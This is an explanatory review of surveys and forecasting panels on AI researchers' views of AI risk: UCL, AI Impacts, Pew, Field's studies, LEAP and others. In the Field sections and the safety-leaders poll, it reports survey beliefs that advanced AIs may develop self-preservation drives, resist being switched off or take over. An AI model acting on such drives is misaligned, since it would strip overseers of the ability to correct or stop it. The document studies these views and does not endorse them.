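| Malicious use | People using AI deliberately to do harm | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing workers | 7.1% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Bias | Unfair results from AI systems | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control | 4.0% |
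| Existential risk | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Nothing | No worries about AI | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | People losing agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

The 3.4% figure, about 126 people, depends on how the team separated existential risk from related concerns. The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12%, more than any single category in the table. The 12% is an upper limit, because some replies fell into more than one category and many had nothing to do with extinction. For example, the paper illustrates alignment and control with a worry about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests, which could apply to a bank's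 lending software.

Nearly 25% of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. Even with generous grouping, worries about how people use AI were about twice as common as worries about advanced AI itself.

These replies show where researchers expect harm to come from more clearly than how bad they expect it to be. Someone who wrote "bad actors" could have been thinking of fake invoices or an engineered pandemic. Karanam notes that few of those worried about misuse described a specific case. One respondent in the malicious-use category did specify that they weren't worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue, only about what people do with much simpler systems.

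Researchers' worries were linked to their expectations about AGI. Even among those who thought AGI inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype worried 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

### Why the critics quote a lower response rate

The UCL paper gives its response rate as 7.6%, but AI Impacts gives it as 4%. The paper counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4% figure matches the share of people whose answers the team analysed.

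AI Impacts compares the 4% with the 15% who responded to its own 2023 survey, but that 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. Comparing the same stage of each survey would be fairer.

| People counted | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the survey | 7.6% | about 18% |
| Reached the end | 5.3% | 14% |
| Included in the analysis | 4.3% | 15% |

AI Impacts had a higher rate at every stage, but in the first two rows its rate is about two and a half times UCL's, rather than almost four times. Dead email addresses may explain a little more of the gap, because AI Impacts leaves failed invitations out of its calculation and the UCL paper doesn't report doing so. In *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) found that 17% of the addresses for a similar survey failed. If the same share of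 UCL's addresses had failed, excluding them would raise its rate from 4.3% to 5.2%.

The UCL paper describes its 7.6% as in line with the 8% in Bao's survey, but the comparison is uneven because Bao counted only people who had completed at least four-fifths of the questions. The closest UCL figure is the 5.3% who finished.

AI Impacts also objects that the team excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires and was not transparent about how it chose whom to survey. The 2026 paper largely answers the second objection by listing the archive sections and dates. It explains the exclusions by saying that the team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had agreed to take part on a consent form, but it doesn't say how many of the 1,058 excluded people had not given that consent.

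A more serious objection is that O'Donovan and colleagues didn't compare the people who replied with those who didn't. They accept that people interested in such questions were probably more willing to answer. Still, for existential risk to match malicious use as a main worry across everyone invited, it would have to be about three times as common among those who didn't reply as among those who did.

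### How 3% and one half can describe the same people

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 50 put the chance that AI will cause human extinction below 5%. Another 47 put it between 5% and 10% but worry most about people using AI for fraud and propaganda, which they think is almost certain to happen within a few years. The last three put the chance of extinction at 40% and worry about it most. Half of the group would therefore answer 5% or more if asked for the chance of extinction, but only 3% would name extinction if asked for their greatest worry.

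The 47 may seem inconsistent. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average, far more than fraud could cause, so anyone who ranked dangers by probability times size would put extinction first. But people tend to worry more about things that are likely, close or part of their own work, and a researcher who builds image generators may think about fake images every day. Another possibility is that the 47 don't fully believe their own 5% and gave it because they had to put a number on a form. The two surveys can't show which explanation is right, because they reached different people and the UCL team didn't ask for the probability of extinction.

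The UCL survey itself contains good evidence that asking researchers for their main worry is a poor way to measure how many have a particular concern. The team also gave respondents a list of ways in which AI could harm people's lives and let them tick as many as they liked. Tech Brew reports that 77% chose misinformation and fake news, and 65% chose the use of personal data without consent. In the open question, only 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy. Since far more researchers were concerned about misinformation than named it in the open question, the 3.4% figure for extinction is not evidence that hardly any were concerned about extinction.

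The subtitle of Karanam's article, "Our survey suggests not", is stronger than an open-ended question can support, but her text is more careful. She writes that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story" and points out that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. The share naming existential risk was also about the same in universities and in industry, which she takes as a sign that the idea has spread beyond a small circle in Silicon Valley.

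### The case for each kind of question

O'Donovan and colleagues think asking researchers for the probability of extinction is a mistake. They argue that the question treats people who build AI as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that a single number hides how uncertain researchers are and how much they disagree. The question also gives researchers no way to say that their main concern is the power of technology companies or the energy that data centres use. O'Donovan and colleagues think the survey organisers' interest in existential risk has shaped the questions.

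The replies covered a wide range of concerns, with 5.1% of respondents worrying most about hype, 5.4% about the public misunderstanding AI, and 1.0% about progress stalling. Few people designing a list of options in advance would have included these answers, and a survey confined to catastrophe would miss all of them.

The argument for asking for probabilities is that a decision about a rare disaster depends on how likely it is, even if few people think of it first. Passengers asked what worries them most about flying might mention delays more often than crashes, but an aviation regulator would still need to know the chance of a crash. AI Impacts can also repeat the same question and see whether the answers change. Comparing two sets of hand-sorted replies would be much harder, since a new team might use different categories.

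AI Impacts concedes that researchers seem to often express more concern about problems other than extinction. The two teams therefore disagree less about what researchers think than about which facts deserve attention. The UCL paper concludes that policymakers should concentrate on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Its results show that this focus would match most researchers' main worries, but not that researchers consider the future risks small enough to ignore.

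The paper also claims that people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it. The variety of replies is weak evidence for this, because 4,000 people can give different answers and each be quite sure. Only 5% of the researchers answered "don't know" when asked whether companies may train models on publicly available material, compared with 25% of the British public in another survey.

### Scientists who see high risks and high benefits

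Bao's survey shows how often scientists are both hopeful and concerned about AI. In March and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Bao wrote to US-based scientists who were the contact author on an AI-related paper between 2010 and 2020. Of the 29,655 people with working addresses, 2,352 (8%) responded, and they were not paid. Slightly under half of them came from computer and information science, and many of the others worked in engineering or medicine.

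Respondents rated how likely AI was to bring benefits and harms, on a scale from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). The scientists were far more hopeful than a 2020 sample of the US public, but about equally concerned. For example, their average rating was 5.3 for AI improving people's health, compared with the public's 4.0. For AI giving some people too much power, the scientists averaged 5.2 and the public 5.1.

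Bao then used a statistical method that groups people by similar patterns of answers. Bao's 2025 journal article with Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard gives a second set of groups, which O'Donovan and colleagues quote.

| Pattern of answers | Scientists, 2022 dissertation | Scientists, 2025 article | US public, 2025 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risks and high benefits | 41% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
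| High benefits, lower risks | 23% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| High risks, lower benefits | 21% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Middling on both | 9% | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Low on both | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

In the dissertation and the article, the largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, and its size hardly differs between the two. The sizes of the other groups change much more. The share of sceptics falls by more than half from the dissertation to the article, although the survey was the same, so that share is not a reliable count of people who hold a definite position.

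In the dissertation, "high risks" refers to greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and job losses, not extinction. The 40.9% therefore can't be compared with the AI Impacts results as a measure of existential worry. It does show that a scientist who praises AI's benefits may also expect serious harm, which an answer to "do the benefits outweigh the risks?" can conceal. Even the most favourable group tended to agree that AI would have unintended consequences, with an average of 3.9 out of 5.

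### Pew's survey of American experts

Between August and October 2024, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the experts' answers with those of 5,410 US adults.

The experts had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 conferences, including leading research meetings such as NeurIPS, conferences on ethics and fairness, and business events such as the AI Summit New York. They therefore included people who apply or study AI as well as those who develop it. Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 people, and about 13% took part. After a trial mailing in August produced very few answers, Pew waited for the academic year to begin, stressed the subject's importance in the invitation and offered a $25 gift card.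 Stressing the subject's importance may have attracted people with strong views, a risk AI Impacts tries to avoid by keeping its invitation vague. Pew warns that the results represent only the experts who responded.

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over the next 20 years | 15% | 35% |
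| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Extremely or very likely that AI will cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 20% | 35% |
| Unlikely that it will do so | 46% | 18% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |

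The remaining third of the experts said that major harm was "somewhat likely" or gave no answer. Pew didn't define "major harm to humans", which could mean anything from many deadly accidents to a global catastrophe, so the 20% is not an estimate of extinction risk and can't be compared with UCL's 3%. It does show that a sizeable minority expected major harm within two decades, even though the group was largely hopeful and only 15% thought AI's overall effect on the country would be negative.

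Experts in the Pew survey and researchers in the UCL survey had similar everyday worries. Inaccurate information was the experts' top concern, followed by impersonation (about two-thirds) and the misuse of personal data (60%). Pew had listed these worries for the experts, whereas the UCL researchers also raised misinformation and privacy unprompted.

### Whether researchers see AI as "normal technology"

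O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. They take the phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Both changed society enormously, so "normal" here does not mean minor, though it sounds that way. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online law journal, predicts that people will misread the label. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that acts on its own and might become superintelligent. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and recommend making society more resilient as the main defence against catastrophic risks.

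Much of their argument concerns speed. Narayanan's slides on the essay distinguish inventing a method, such as the large language model, from building products with it, early adoption, and later changes in how people live and work. A model can improve in months, while a hospital takes years to reorganise around it. The first question in his outline is how soon AI's transformative effects will unfold, so a person can regard AI as normal technology and still expect it to transform society.

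Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and advice on how to treat it. The UCL survey gives some support to the description, since researchers' worries about AI in 2024 were mostly about what people would do with it, as they might be with any powerful tool.

The survey doesn't test the prediction, because the team didn't ask whether superintelligence is possible or how quickly AI would change society, and a person can worry about fraud today while expecting superintelligence in 2050. The finding that 51% of respondents called AGI inevitable is in some tension with the paper's conclusion, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who also discuss a future with advanced AI. On the advice, two-thirds of respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, but people who fear superintelligence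 could agree with that as easily as people who regard AI as an ordinary product.

The answers also predate reasoning models, as Tech Brew points out. By late 2026 AI agents were doing a growing share of AI research, so researchers who had worried mainly about human users in 2024 might now answer differently.

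## Who is more concerned, and why researchers disagree

The large surveys show that AI researchers disagree about the dangers of AI, but they provide little evidence of why. Field (2025) looked for reasons in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asking 111 AI experts which common claims about the risk they accepted and how well they knew AI safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field and two colleagues later interviewed 25 researchers about the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research. People at the leading companies took this more seriously than academics did.

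### Tools or agents

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and members of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge that Field was on. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field based the statements on objections raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers.

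| Statement (selected) | Agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
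| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

(The averages for safety researchers and industry fit groups of only seven and fourteen people, so a single answer could move them noticeably.)

Field describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree with the first three statements and to want AGI sooner. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop their own drives, think researchers should be concerned, and want more caution. If AI is a tool, the danger comes mainly from the people who use it, but if it is more like another species, the danger can come from the AI itself, and people can't safely assume they could switch it off. Two researchers can therefore agree about what today's models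 can do and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe.

Not every researcher fits one of the two outlooks, though, because Field identified them by looking at which answers tended to go together. Since 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both, assuming the same people answered both questions. These researchers may think that the public debate exaggerates a risk that still deserves professional attention.

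The 77% figure (78% in Field's abstract) is high for a survey of this kind, but the statement is easy to accept. Someone can think researchers should be concerned about catastrophes without expecting one, much as engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing. Respondents also had different catastrophes in mind. One wrote that people wrongly picture a rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news and growing inequality. People learned from the consent form that the survey was about AI safety, so those who find the subject tiresome had a reason to close it.

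Respondents were almost evenly split on when to build AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of those who answered, 23% wanted it as fast as possible and 28% wanted it soon but not as fast as possible, while 42% preferred "eventually, but not soon" and 7% said never.

### Whether knowledge makes researchers worry

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms from AI safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the rest knew a little about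 it.

Some respondents may have known the idea without the name, since 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Researchers also specialise, and many know little about neighbouring areas. For example, 43% knew at most the name of empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning theory.

People who knew the safety terms were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% (three or four people) thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

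Across the whole sample, the link was weak. The strongest correlation, between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and believing that people can always turn AIs off, was −0.30, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Respondents who knew the terms had a somewhat different picture of what AI is, but they were hardly more likely to agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (correlations between −0.06 and 0.09).

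Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. This is plausible, since a researcher who assumes that someone can always switch an AI system off might reconsider after reading that a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent that.

In a small test of whether reading changes minds, Field randomly assigned each survey respondent one of four short texts and asked for the same ratings before and after. Three texts warned about advanced technology: an excerpt from Stuart Russell on AI alignment, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near-future scenario. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but their views shifted only slightly towards concern,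 and the results were too uncertain to show that any text had an effect.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the test could have missed a modest effect. People also learn much less from a few minutes with an excerpt than from months of study. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that one good article would change most sceptics' minds. One respondent understood the argument but thought it was bad, objecting that the text extrapolated "naively" from a set of data points.

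Concern may instead lead people to learn about AI safety. Someone who fears losing control of AI has more reason to read about scalable oversight than someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software. A survey that questions people only once can't show whether the concern or the knowledge came first. The same problem applies to the AI Impacts survey's finding that people who had thought more about the subject gave extinction a higher probability. Both effects could also occur in the same person, who starts reading because of a little worry and becomes more worried as a result.

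Field's recruitment method could have produced much of the link. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship, whose members probably know the terms and probably joined because they were worried. In a small sample, a handful of such people can create a correlation. Field scored familiarity from 0 ("never heard of it") to 4 ("know it well"). If the safety researchers averaged 3.5 for instrumental convergence, their presence would give a correlation of about −0.2 between knowing the term and calling catastrophic risks overstated, even if the two were unrelated among everyone else. That is close to the −0.23 Field found. The same calculation explains only about half of the −0.30 correlation between familiarity and the belief about turning AIs off, so the two may be linked among other researchers too.

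Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show how much of the link remains. To find out whether knowledge causes concern, someone would need to teach the material properly to a random half of a group of ordinary machine learning researchers, then compare the two halves' views some months later.

### The prospect of automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews from August and September 2025. Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work of building better models, which consists largely of choosing experiments, writing code, running it and interpreting the results. The interviewers used a broad definition that included any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models.

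The time of skilled researchers currently limits how fast AI improves, and AI systems that could replace them would remove that limit. This is the main route to an intelligence explosion, the self-reinforcing speed-up that AI Impacts asked about. Researchers who think this will happen may expect decades of progress within a few years, while those who doubt it have reason to expect something closer to the present pace.

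Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about what might stop it. Shortages of computing power came up in eleven interviews, and shortages of data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected the second to be harder to automate. A PhD student said that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas will be important. If that student is right, progress would still depend on human judgement even with AI doing most of the work in a laboratory.

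Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner or grow larger. In 17 interviews, people feared that regulators and the public would fall behind, and in six they feared that whoever automated research first would gain too much power. Some of those who were worried did not expect explosive growth. Sixteen of the transcripts contain technical doubts about it, though only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

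The figure of 20 in 25 can't be applied to the whole field. Of the 182 people invited, seven who accepted had written about relevant topics and eight came from related conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from a training programme in AI safety. The participants also spent most of an hour discussing automated research before comparing it with other risks, which could have made it seem more pressing. When the UCL team asked thousands of researchers for their main worry without suggesting one, only a small minority mentioned anything similar.

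Field and colleagues acknowledge that one person devised the categories for the answers, and nobody checked whether a second person would have agreed. Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal or government use, but in the results section, half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly expected companies to keep them internal. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages.

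The topic has since become less speculative. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research.

### Labs and universities

Seven of the interviewees worked at *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. Most of the current lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas.

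The interviewees attributed much of the difference to what each group could comfortably discuss. Every interviewee at a frontier lab reported regular conversations about AI improving itself, and one said that company leaders "talk openly" about the worries. One PhD student said that a postdoc or student in academia who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

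Interviewees from the labs explained the disagreement in a way that favoured their own side. A former lab researcher said that insiders have "first-person experience of how fast things have gone" and have watched earlier objections fail. A current lab researcher found academics "less clued in" than many members of the public. Sceptics replied that companies need investors, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate what their systems will do. Interviewees at the labs also said that firm believers tend to leave universities for the labs, which would widen the gap between the two even if nobody changed their mind after arriving.

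Former lab employees can help in comparing these explanations, because they have seen the work from inside but no longer depend on the company for their salary. Their views on the path to automated research were mixed, which doesn't clearly support either explanation. The comparison can't settle the question, because there were only four former employees and people who leave a lab may differ from those who stay.

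Not every academic or lab researcher fits the description. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher expected gradual, visible change rather than a sudden breakthrough. A professor from China said that AI companies there concentrate on applications and "just want to use AI to make some money". The outlook that interviewees associated with labs may therefore be specific to Silicon Valley.

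The surveys also don't show the same divide between academia and industry in general. In Field's earlier survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, and in the AI Impacts survey the two groups gave the same median probability of extinction. Most people who work on AI in industry work outside the companies that the interviewers counted as frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI).

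Many academics may have aims other than building intelligent systems. Only 16.2% of the researchers surveyed by Højer and colleagues regarded developing such systems as a research goal, and they were more likely than the rest to consider current systems intelligent. Someone working on translation or medical imaging does not need to ask when AGI will arrive to do their job.

An informal poll suggests that some AI researchers hear little about AGI. In late 2024, Leo Gao bet friends that half the people at NeurIPS would not know what AGI is. He asked people in the conference hall what the letters stood for (leogao, *My hobby*, 2026). Of the 38 who answered, 24 (63%) knew. Some of the others guessed "artificial generative intelligence".

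The sample was so small that the true figure for people passing through the hall could easily be 50% or 75%. Gao did not record who was a researcher or a native English speaker, and some people refused to answer. Some may also know the idea without knowing what the letters stand for. Still, if AGI were a routine topic of conversation at the field's largest conference, as it is at the labs, nearly everyone there would probably know the term.

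### Asking people who work on AI safety

Who is surveyed makes the largest difference when the respondents work on existential risk for a living. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The table shows them beside results from the most similar question in the AI Impacts survey and from a tiny poll that Gao ran in 2025 at ICLR, another machine learning conference.

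| Who answered | Number of people | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts 2023 (extinction or similar within 100 years) | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| People at ICLR 2025, asked by Gao for their "p(doom)" | 21 | 10% | 18.7% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 (extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100) | 59 | 25% | 34.1% |

The lowest answer from any safety leader was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers. Nine of the 59 safety leaders answered 70% or more. The wording of the two larger surveys is similar enough that it probably explains little of the fivefold difference between their medians. The more than two years of rapid progress between the surveys may explain some of it, but the AI Impacts median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, even though the technology changed greatly.

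The safety leaders also expected AGI early, defined as machines able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2033, and 73% put that date no later than 2035. In 2023, the typical AI Impacts respondent asked to name a date for the automation of every job said 70 years, or about 2093. The difference in definitions explains part of the gap, because the last tenth of jobs could take a long time to automate. Several of the safety leaders said they had chosen later dates because of manual work.

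People rarely join this field unless they already think the danger is serious. Those who expect AGI to be a century away, or who worry mainly about present harms such as bias, are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Some attendees had also read others' memos before answering, which may have drawn their views closer together. A comment on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* makes a similar point about surveys of researchers who work on long-term AI. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, but it would be misleading to cite them as evidence that most philosophers do.

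The comparison also shows why the specialists' answers are hard to dismiss. Philosophers of religion know the arguments about God better than other philosophers do, whatever first drew them to the subject, and safety researchers have usually spent more time on arguments about AI risk than other computer scientists have. The safety researchers' 25% could reflect better knowledge, prior conviction or both, and Field's survey of 111 experts can't distinguish between these explanations either.

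Even this group disagreed about the danger. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought the future might not be bad even then. Others counted disempowerment only if few or no human values survived. When asked where their community should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 chose the risk of people using AI to seize power, for instance to create a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the group leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing AI systems themselves from taking over, mainly because of the answers of those who expected AGI after 2032.

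## Forecasting panels, and how expert predictions have fared

Most people in the surveys described so far answered once, often within minutes, and nobody later checked whether they were right. The organisers of a forecasting panel bring the same people back, ask for their reasons and score their answers against events. By December 2026, some forecasts for specific dates could be checked, and most of those about AI's abilities had underestimated the pace of progress.

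### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts on various dangers and 89 *superforecasters* estimated the chance of disasters this century. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams where each group could try to persuade the other. Karger and colleagues reported the median forecasts in 2023.

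| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

Months of argument barely changed either side's views, and their final estimates of the probability of extinction still differed about eightfold. If the groups had disagreed mainly because one lacked facts that the other had, sharing those facts should have narrowed the gap. They may have differed instead over how far to trust an argument about something that has never happened.

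Neither group was clearly the better authority. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve fairly quickly and often have precedents. The AI experts knew the technology but had no comparable forecasting record. Both groups predicted at least one nearer-term milestone too late. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

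### Who sits on LEAP

The institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three monthly surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

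Murphy and colleagues looked for people a government might consult, such as highly cited scientists, contributors to leading models and staff of well-known think tanks. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on their lists took part, no better than the response rates of the large surveys. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered, while staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Reweighting the answers to correct for both imbalances hardly changed the main results.

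Panellists put in more effort than most survey respondents. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. They also compete for accuracy prizes, which the institute awards using scoring rules that reward honest forecasts. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 20%, 0.20 by saying 0% and 0.25 by saying 50%.

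Computer scientists gave much the same forecasts as the other experts, and differences between the four groups were small and rarely statistically significant. This counts against the popular idea that economists are more skeptical of AI than people in the industry. However, the team recruited many of its economists through their AI papers or attendance at AI conferences, so they may not be typical of their profession. Most groups also had only about 70 people, so modest differences could have gone undetected.

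Individuals within each group disagreed far more. On questions where panellists gave a range, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Three scenarios and a wording error

In the first survey, the institute described three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
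|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can handle about half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | AI can handle almost all jobs that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Science | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Rapid improvements, made with human assistants | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Robots at home | Can make coffee in some modern homes, slowly and with some help | Can do so in any American home as fast as most people | Can do so anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

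The descriptions cover what AI could do reliably and affordably, whether or not anyone uses it. The institute told panellists that progress might be uneven and asked them to choose the best overall match.

The white paper first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the team had asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

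A forecast of how a group will vote differs from the probability that something is true. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, should have answered 23%. A panellist who gave rapid progress a 5% chance, and expected 80% of the panel to choose it if it happened and 20% if it didn't, should also have answered 23% (0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%). In the published figure, both answers count as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

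Bouchard spotted the mistake in November 2025, and the blogger titotal helped persuade the institute to fix it. The team changed the wording in three places, according to titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

The correction makes the report accurate but doesn't show what the experts believed. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too, because the scenarios filled more than three pages. The answers alone don't show how many respondents ignored the part about the panel, but if most did, 23% may be close to their real average.

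The institute chose the awkward wording so that it could score the forecasts. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Karger also argued that the wording separates a stubborn panellist's own view from their forecast of what colleagues will say. But panellists can't express both in one number, and titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that can be scored. The error affected one of 18 questions, and the institute's other main findings don't depend on it.

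Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, especially in household robotics, and that presenting it as the minimum may have raised people's expectations. That may be true of robots, but progress in mathematics has already exceeded the slow scenario.

### The newest waves

LEAP has also asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. Panellists assign probabilities to levels of impact, from that of a leading brand of windscreen wiper to that of the rise of humans. Level 8, "technology of the century", includes electricity, and level 9, "technology of the millennium", includes agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. In summer 2025, experts on average gave a 32% chance of level 9 or above, and the public gave 22%.

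When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, experts gave 35% to level 8 and 35% to the two levels above it. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. On average, the experts moved up by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters by 0.39. After a year of fast progress, nearly three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

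The same wave included a question on AGI. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

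This question also refers to the panel's future opinion, but the experts answered it with a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, a middle date of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The institute's headline gives 2050 without that condition. For someone who held all of these median answers, the overall chance of AGI would reach 50% in the late 2050s, because there would be a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive by 2100. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had a median of 2033 for a definition that also covered physical jobs.

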